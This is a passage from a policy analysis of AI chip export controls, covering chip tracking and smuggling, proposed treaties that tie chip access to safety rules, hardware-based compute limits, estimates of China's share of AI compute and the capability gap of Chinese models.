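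The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would add work for ten employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy fewer than 400 chips. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. It does not mention the additional inspectors abroad that BIS would need if it relied on audits or had to investigate many missing replies.

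### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids such features. This slightly overstates the June text, which does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch but leaves the department's other powers unchanged. The act would not itself let anyone turn off a diverted chip.

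Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has given a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but it fits what Nvidia has done since.

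In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed at the time that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States must use the software to verify what chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. That same week, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had to answer questions in Congress about diversion.

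In March it was reasonable to object that this kind of system was untested, at least worldwide. The objection that it is infeasible is much less convincing now that Nvidia requires something similar of its own customers. Coverage is still small. *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, which is under 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's production for 2026 alone. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest in checking on chips it sells, because reporting missing chips could lose it a large customer. For this reason, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

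### Signs that enforcement is failing

Officials can look for diverted chips without knowing the total amount of smuggling. One sign is a buyer with more chips than it could plausibly use. Prosecutors allege that the front company in the Supermicro case had nowhere to store or run the servers it ordered. Electricity supply is a rough check. If an importer's data centres have much less power than its purchases require, officials should ask where the rest of the chips are. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, for example, would need about 170 megawatts before cooling if each used as much power as the H100s in Amazon's cluster, and newer chips need more.

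The speed at which new chips reach China is also evidence of how well enforcement works, because even moderately effective enforcement should make the newest chips the hardest to find. The diversion of B200s in the Supermicro case allegedly began in April 2025, early in that chip's life, and by that summer the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available model on the Chinese black market.

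Prices are a more ambiguous sign of smuggling. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A shrinking premium could mean that smuggling has become easier, but it could also mean that buyers have found lawful chips or Chinese ones. To tell which, officials would have to compare prices with what Huawei and Nvidia were selling in China at the time.

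Arrests are probably the least reliable sign. The Justice Department has charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, which could reflect better policing, more smuggling or both. BIS could make its record easier to judge by publishing how many exported chips it tried to check each year and how many it could not find.

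## Making chip access depend on safety rules

Even if BIS found every diverted chip, an American developer could still buy a hundred thousand AI chips and train any model it liked. Foreign buyers face conditions, but these mostly limit who can get and use the chips. For example, Chinese buyers of the H200 must screen their remote users but don't have to test their models for dangerous abilities.

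Several proposals would make access to chips depend on conduct. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would reserve large sales for states that regulate their AI developers. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let states keep large numbers of chips only if they gave up large training runs. Other researchers want to build the limits into the chips.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

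Belfield's proposal starts with domestic rules. A developer planning a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP would have to notify its government and, eventually, submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. It would also have to protect the finished model from theft, let auditors see how it used its largest data centres, and have the model independently tested before release.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop common safeguards from these national rules and monitor whether states applied them. The Secure Chips Agreement would make large exports depend on the agency's findings, and Belfield would introduce it in four phases:

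1. Companies report chip transfers to a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers keep chain-of-custody records, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Members require security features in new chips, such as location checks or a need for renewed permission to run.
4. Members withhold large quantities of chips from states outside the agency's safeguards.

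Only the fourth phase makes access depend on safety. The others would serve any export control, including one aimed only at China, and the Chip Security Act could introduce parts of them. Belfield counts it as an advantage that governments can put the other phases in place now and decide about the fourth later, but they could also complete the others and never adopt the fourth.

The precedent for making chip access depend on safety rules is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, thirteen years after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded. The treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. The safeguards give suppliers some assurance about buyers, who have a reason to accept them because they could otherwise be refused supplies. Belfield compares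 training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. The controlled goods would be a small part of the chip trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of chips made with the most advanced processes, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

The agency would shape the safeguards, but the governments of the supplier countries, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would have the power to refuse a sale. A state that rejected the safeguards would keep the chips it had and could still buy small quantities, but it would fall further behind with each new generation.

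It is much harder to see how the agreement would bind the United States. An American company would lose access to chips only if Washington passed and enforced the necessary rules. Belfield was writing before the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs. If the agency then found the United States non-compliant, Taiwan would have to stop shipping Nvidia's chips to American data centres. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse, because it depends on American arms. The NPT is similarly lopsided, since the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises accept inspections only voluntarily.

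Some importing countries might welcome the agreement because Belfield's scheme would give them a standard to meet. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Poland and India could not have moved into the top tier whatever they did. But the United States has recently moved in the opposite direction from Belfield's scheme, giving licence-free access to the government and certain companies of the United Arab Emirates, a country Belfield thought might lose access for lack of effective AI rules.

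One objection is that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips. Belfield adds that it would also encourage training methods that need less computing power. He replies that export controls already do all this, which is still true. He also says that most assessments found little diversion of chips, but Epoch AI's estimate casts doubt on that finding. He accepts that China might see the agreement as hostile.

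### A treaty to halt large training runs

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. The limits are set below current practice to leave a margin for error and for better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the main limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models under the draft.

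Under the treaty, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would check on site that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing. Sixteen H100s can reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a small American university group might need a Chinese inspector's written approval. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

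The draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. The maximum is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the paper assumes that a training run achieves half of that:

10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

An owner of 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could do small experiments in private but would struggle to complete a forbidden run. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the limit, and their owner could keep them only in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. For comparison, the BIS rule on remote access applies above about 760 H100s.

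An appendix sets out how governments would find the chips that already exist, starting with the biggest clusters.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Target for registration | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP | Main ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellite images, power use, mandatory reports |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians, inspections |
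| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Sales records, undercover operations, black-market investigations |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reports, payments to owners who hand chips over, undercover operations |

The schedule in the appendix conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix is more believable, since by the paper's own account clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government hiding its own chips is a bigger problem. A secret site with 1,000 H100s would be hard to see from space and could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which draw as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one. For smaller sites, the treaty would depend heavily on spies and whistleblowers, and members would offer informants asylum.

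Members could also request inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. However, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

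The United States and China would also control almost everything else. They could veto the technical body's decisions and amend the treaty without the other members' consent, whereas an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The council could admit more members, but France or India would have little reason to accept rules that the two governments could change without them.

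A state that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and members would need permission to sell it other processors made at the 28-nanometre generation or better, including the main chips in modern phones and laptops. It might still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the paper suggests that members could end this too. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members could also use these measures against a member that broke the rules, but the threat of military action is much less believable between the United States and China because carrying it out would risk nuclear war.

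A member could leave after a year's notice if it first gave up or destroyed its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The NPT requires only three months' notice and doesn't require a departing member to give up equipment. A government that left because it felt threatened would be very unlikely to hand over its chips. In practice, this clause would mainly give the remaining members a justification for acting against that government.

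Of these proposals, the treaty would restrict American companies the most. They could not train larger models, and they would have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have at least as much to protect from inspectors.

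The United States and China would probably join only if both came to believe that superintelligence threatened them whoever built it. Scher and colleagues judged that neither was concerned enough in mid-2025. If both were, each would have a reason to stop as long as it could check that the other had stopped too. China might find this easier to accept, since it was behind in the race. The paper suggests beginning with hotlines, exchanges of data centre locations and advance notice of large training runs. Those steps seem useful even without a halt, because a government that knows what its rival is training is less likely to act on a false alarm.

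### Building the limits into chips

Either agreement would need some control over what buyers do with their chips after delivery. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to build that control into the hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) similarly calls for hard caps on computation, written into law and built into AI chips, for both training and running models.

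One method is a licence with a quota. The chip counts its operations, and a regulator issues a digitally signed file that permits a certain number of them. When the chip reaches that number, it stops or slows drastically until it receives another file. The file can arrive on a physical storage device, so the method works without an internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can activate after purchase, which shows that part of the idea is commercially practical.

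A quota on each chip does not by itself limit the size of a training run. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) in a month. If every licence allowed that much, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month without any chip exceeding its quota. To limit the run, the regulator would have to know which chips were working together. With a simple counter, the regulator also could not tell whether a chip was training a model or answering customers' questions, so a quota tight enough to stop training could shut down a hospital's software.

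A more ambitious design puts a second, secure processor next to each AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation that produced it. A regulator could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the total computation, even if the developer had split the work among many chips. No working version exists, and its designers expect strong physical security to take several years to develop.

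Another method limits the speed of the links between chips. Chips in a small group could exchange data at full speed, but their connections to other groups would be slow. In 2023 BIS asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group, compared with up to 900 between linked H100s. The group could still run finished models, but training a large model across many groups would be very inefficient. This method is becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves doubt its long-term value.

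Ansari rated twenty hardware-related methods in April 2026 by how close they were to use. The ones that matter most here are:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records; inspections of data centres | Usable now |
| Chip registries; location checks by software | Near term |
| Limits on the size of clusters, enforced through the data centre's cabling and equipment | Near term |
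| Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Licences and off-switches enforced by the chip's hardware | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically | Speculative |

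Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about licences. They expect that within a year manufacturers could add one through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, though they accept that well-resourced attackers could tamper with it. Such a licence might be enough to deter a company that fears prosecution, but it would not stop a government with a good laboratory.

Security circuits would use few of a chip's transistors, so space is not the main obstacle. One design scatters 10,000 circuits of up to 40,000 transistors each across the chip, which would be at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for defences against someone who measures the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage. A state could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but it could not afford to do this by hand for thousands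 and would do better to insert a hidden flaw at the factory. Ansari therefore recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, which is more achievable than making a chip that nobody can break.

Time is the more serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chip companies began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A few governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Anyone who expects, as Amodei does, extremely capable AI by 2027 should not rely on hardware that is five years away.

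Whoever issues the licences would control who can use the chips. If the United States alone issued them, a state that refused the safety rules could lose the use of chips it had already paid for. In one version, an expired licence cuts a chip to 1% of its normal speed. Many governments would find this intolerable, and it would give buyers a strong reason to choose Huawei's chips instead. Chinese officials have already objected to alleged security risks in the H20. Several governments could share the power to issue licences, but then American developers might need foreign approval to use American chips, and nobody has designed such a system in detail.

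Export law could require these features only in chips that leave the country. To bind American developers, Congress would have to require them in chips sold at home as well.

For the next few years, a safety condition on large chip purchases would have to rely on inspections and cloud records. Both depend on the buyer's cooperation, but a seller can demand it before shipping the next order.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

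Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by measuring the material itself. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so a sample shows whether a plant has gone beyond civilian needs. Examining a chip doesn't show what it is used for, because the same H100 can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. An AI inspector therefore has to learn what the owner is computing, which can expose trade secrets and private data. Withholding chips also disrupts ordinary life more than withholding highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses.

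The IAEA also has a fairly stable estimate of how much material is dangerous. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. That amount depends mostly on physics, whereas the dangerous number of chips depends on software. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a single H100 will be able to do within three years what 16 can do today. A limit on clusters would then have to extend to equipment that many people own. For this reason, the draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and better AI chips, which goes well beyond anything in the NPT.

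The restriction on chip research would also weaken Belfield's agreement, which has power over buyers because their chips soon go out of date. If all members stopped developing better chips, a refusing state's old stock would remain competitive until it wore out.

Chips are also easier to smuggle than nuclear material, because they are not radioactive and border detectors cannot pick them out. A thief can copy a trained model without removing the original, so the theft would not show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would.

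The NPT's record supports Belfield's agreement better than it supports a halt. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and then built them too. Most people consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states far lower than it would have been. An agreement on chips with a similar record would leave a few developers unregulated but bring most of the others under some supervision, which would be a real gain. A halt fails if anyone builds even one superintelligence, so a halt treaty that failed as often as the NPT has would do little more than delay that.

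## Measuring who ends up with the computing power

After four years of limits, China's share of the world's AI compute is about a twentieth if we count the chips its companies own, a tenth if we count the chips in the country, and an eighth if we count all the chips its companies can use. The United States is far ahead by all three measures.

### Location, ownership and use

In an October 2026 estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so analysts can follow most of them from there.

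Two countries' customs records don't always agree, though. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. A share estimated from customs records may therefore include some smuggled chips and miss others.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

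The eighth includes both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source it could find in the spring of 2026.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
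| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Most of the difference between the three shares disappears once they cover the same chips. The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5% is about a million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling adds 660,000, and Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei add about 200,000. The total is then 1.9 million, or a little over 9%, which is close to the customs figure. Adding the million that are rented gives 2.9 million, close to ChinaTalk's total. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

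ChinaTalk also estimated how many chips China's AI services and training runs need, and found that they need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that only 20% of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, which again gave a total of 2.8 million. But it considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100s, not far below the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

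Whether a policy has succeeded could depend on which measure is used. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a December 2025 proposal by John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. China is already over the cap if we count the compute located there, which is about 14% of the American total. It is under the cap if we count the compute it owns, which is about 7% of what the five largest US cloud and internet companies own. It is over again if we count the compute it uses, at 16% or more. Use is the best measure for a government trying to keep China behind, since a model trained in Johor, Malaysia, is as good as one trained in Beijing. Location matters more to a government that may one day want to inspect the chips or switch them off.

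Ownership is also a poor guide to which American developers have compute. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned very few chips, hardly appear in its ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all compute inside China. It also notes that of the 20 million sold, perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

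Better figures on use would have to come from the cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

### The largest Chinese and American sites

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power and uses 170 megawatts. The analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the electricity use and the number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the chip count as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

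The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.15 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Horinger is about as big as the largest AI data centre of August 2024, a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, fewer than the 200,000 that the first Colossus had in February 2025.

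Electricity does not explain America's seven-to-one lead over China in AI compute, because its lead in data centre power is only a little over two to one. The United States has 56 gigawatts of working data centre capacity and China 24, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), and China is building or has announced another 50. China also builds data centres faster, typically in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. But it lacks good chips to put in them, and Nvidia's latest chips do about two and a half times as much computing per unit of electricity as China's.

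Comparing single sites can mislead, however, because Chinese companies also train on rented clusters abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese clusters as a lower bound, since so little is public. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reports that just over 60 large sites, built or under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world total. Three of these sites are in China. A government that monitored only the 60 or so large sites would miss nearly three-quarters of the world's computing power.

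### The rest of the world

If the United States has 72% and China 10%, all other countries together have about 18%. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the United States at 75% of the performance in its dataset and China at 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. It also found that Britain, Germany and Japan now play only marginal roles. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* reports an Oxford analysis that found AI-capable data centres in only 33 countries, and compute suited to training advanced models in 24.

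Many of the chips in these countries also serve users elsewhere. Eighteen per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 3.6 million chips, and the chips that ChinaTalk thinks China rents would make up more than a quarter of those if they were all in third countries. American cloud companies own many of the others. Malaysia can therefore host a great deal of AI compute while its own universities and companies use very little of it.

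### From chips to training runs

A stock of chips is easier to judge as a number of training runs. If H100s work at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 100 days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) needs about 145,000 chips. The table shows how many such runs each stock could support at once if it were used for nothing else.

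| Stock | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese companies' own chips, end of 2025 | 1 million | 35 | 7 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.15 million | 40 | 8 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 59 | 12 |
| All compute available to China | 2.8 million | 97 | 19 |
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million | 173 | 35 |

Nobody could achieve the larger numbers, because the chips are of different makes, sit in many buildings and belong to competing companies, and most of them are already being used to serve users. ChinaTalk estimates demand at 431,000 H100-equivalents for running finished models and 128,000, or 23% of the total, for training. If the same proportion of the 2.8 million were free for training, China could do 22 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or four the size of Grok 4's. The 128,000 would be enough for four of the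 smaller runs or not quite one of the larger.

If six leading companies split the 128,000 chips equally, each would have about 21,000. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 136 days, and one like Grok 4's would take nearly two years. Developers also need many of their chips for experiments, so they could not use all of them for a final training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training and serving its public models.

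The same discount applies to American companies, but they have much more compute. OpenAI could have completed a training run like Grok 4's in under 100 days using a tenth of the compute it had at the end of 2025.

The discounted numbers are more useful for most purposes, but a government worried about a determined state should also consider the higher ones. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips and suspend some services for a few months. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies could easily concentrate their compute this way because they compete so fiercely. A state order might overcome that rivalry, but it would not make the chips work well together.

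### China's purchases before and after each rule

ChinaTalk's estimate of legal imports shows how purchases changed as the rules did.

| Period | Main chips sold to China | H100-equivalents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years before October 2022 | A100 | 63,000 | 2,600 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 155,000 | 13,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20, AMD's MI308X | 245,000 | 14,000 |

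Legal purchases rose fivefold after the first rule. Demand rose sharply when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the A800 and H800 did arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. Under the second rule, purchases measured this way barely grew, while the rest of the world bought far more each year. The rule of April 2025 had the clearest immediate effect. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the following quarter, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

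Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out much of what China gained in the third period. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s, but they equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which matters most for running finished models.

The American share of the world's new AI compute followed a different pattern, hardly moving in the two years after the first rule and then jumping. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives Epoch AI's yearly figures: the United States received between 60% and 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The April 2025 restriction could explain the jump, but so could a boom in American spending, and the United States may have gained some of that share from countries other than China.

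### Spending, Chinese policy and shortages

American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese ones in 2026 under almost any rules. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American cloud and internet companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That 7.5-to-one ratio is about the same as the ratio of American to Chinese compute since 2022.

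The limits did have an effect. Chinese companies probably spend less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want, and the chips they do buy are slower. But spending explains why China's share can fall while its stock grows. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country has to expand its purchases that fast to keep its share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than ChinaTalk's total for all the chips inside China.

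Since the middle of 2025, Beijing has also been limiting purchases. Its regulators banned imports of the H20 and another scaled-down Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, citing Reuters, reports that they have also told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Data centres that choose Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. Both governments also delayed sales of the H200. When Brookings examined those sales, American security reviews were unfinished and Chinese import rules were pending. Nobody can say how much of the shortfall since mid-2025 is due to American policy alone.

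Shortages affect the comparison too. Nvidia's chips for China need the same memory, wafers and packaging as its chips for everyone else. When those are scarce, a chip that can't be sold to China goes to another buyer, often an American one, so the restriction widens the gap by both lowering China's total and raising the other buyer's. When supply is plentiful, the restriction only lowers China's total.

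### What China might have bought

The most explicit attempt to estimate the effect of unrestricted sales is Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). It considers the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price, and counts compute in B300-equivalents. For 2026 it assumes that American companies' designs supply 6.89 million and Chinese ones 167,000, and that the United States gets 75% of the American-designed chips that don't go to China. When supply is fixed, America's advantage is

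0.75 × (6.89 million − chips sold or smuggled to China) ÷ (167,000 + chips sold or smuggled to China)

With no legal sales and no smuggling, the advantage over China is a factor of 31. If smugglers obtain 4% of the American-designed chips, it drops to about 11, because China makes so few chips itself that even a little smuggling greatly changes the ratio. With legal sales near their pre-2022 scale, the advantage would be about four or less, and in the most aggressive scenario China would have slightly more computing power.

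The think tank repeated the exercise for the H200 in December 2025. It found an American advantage of 21 to 49 times without sales or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited sales. The ranges are wide partly because it is uncertain whether developers will use the newest chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

These scenarios probably overstate what China would have bought. The moderate ones assume that China would again provide 26% of Nvidia's revenue, its share before the controls. That share dates from before the American spending boom and probably includes many gaming chips. The Institute for Progress also expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s because Beijing had not restricted them, but Chinese customs reportedly barred the chip a month later.

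Other estimates have an unclear baseline. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 890,000 H200s, which it takes as the most the January 2026 terms allow, would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. The same number of chips would be an increase of about 100% relative to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, and about a third relative to the 2.8 million that China could already use. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the same terms could allow up to 2 million H200s. McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations instead compares sales with future production, and estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028.

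A rough estimate of the limits' effect in 2026 is still possible. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with a ban and some smuggling, the United States would gain 11 or 12 times as much new compute as China. Without limits, that ratio might have been about 4 if Chinese companies had bought chips on their old scale, or 7.5 if compute had followed present spending. On those figures, the limits multiplied the ratio by between 1.5 and 3. The effect may be nearer the top of that range because present spending already reflects the limits, or nearer the bottom because Beijing has imposed its own restrictions and China also rents chips.

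All these calculations take China's own production as given, but the controls on chipmaking machines have reduced it too. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without them SMIC would have obtained at least one EUV machine and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. If that is right, the machine controls may have deprived China of more compute over the decade than the chip controls, though their effect would be slower.

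## Estimating the effect on capable training runs

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Chip limits are worth having as a safety measure only if they change what models can do and when, so the small gap in ability needs explaining.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates are made by matching a Chinese or open-weight model's test score to the first American or closed model that scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of ability, counting only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests that anyone can read from private ones.

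The most relevant measurements for safety are in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and then on attacking simulated networks autonomously. CAISI, its American counterpart, runs similar tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for cyber skills. In the table, Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and GLM models from its competitor Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI.

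| Models | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Public | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models | Private | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
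| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |

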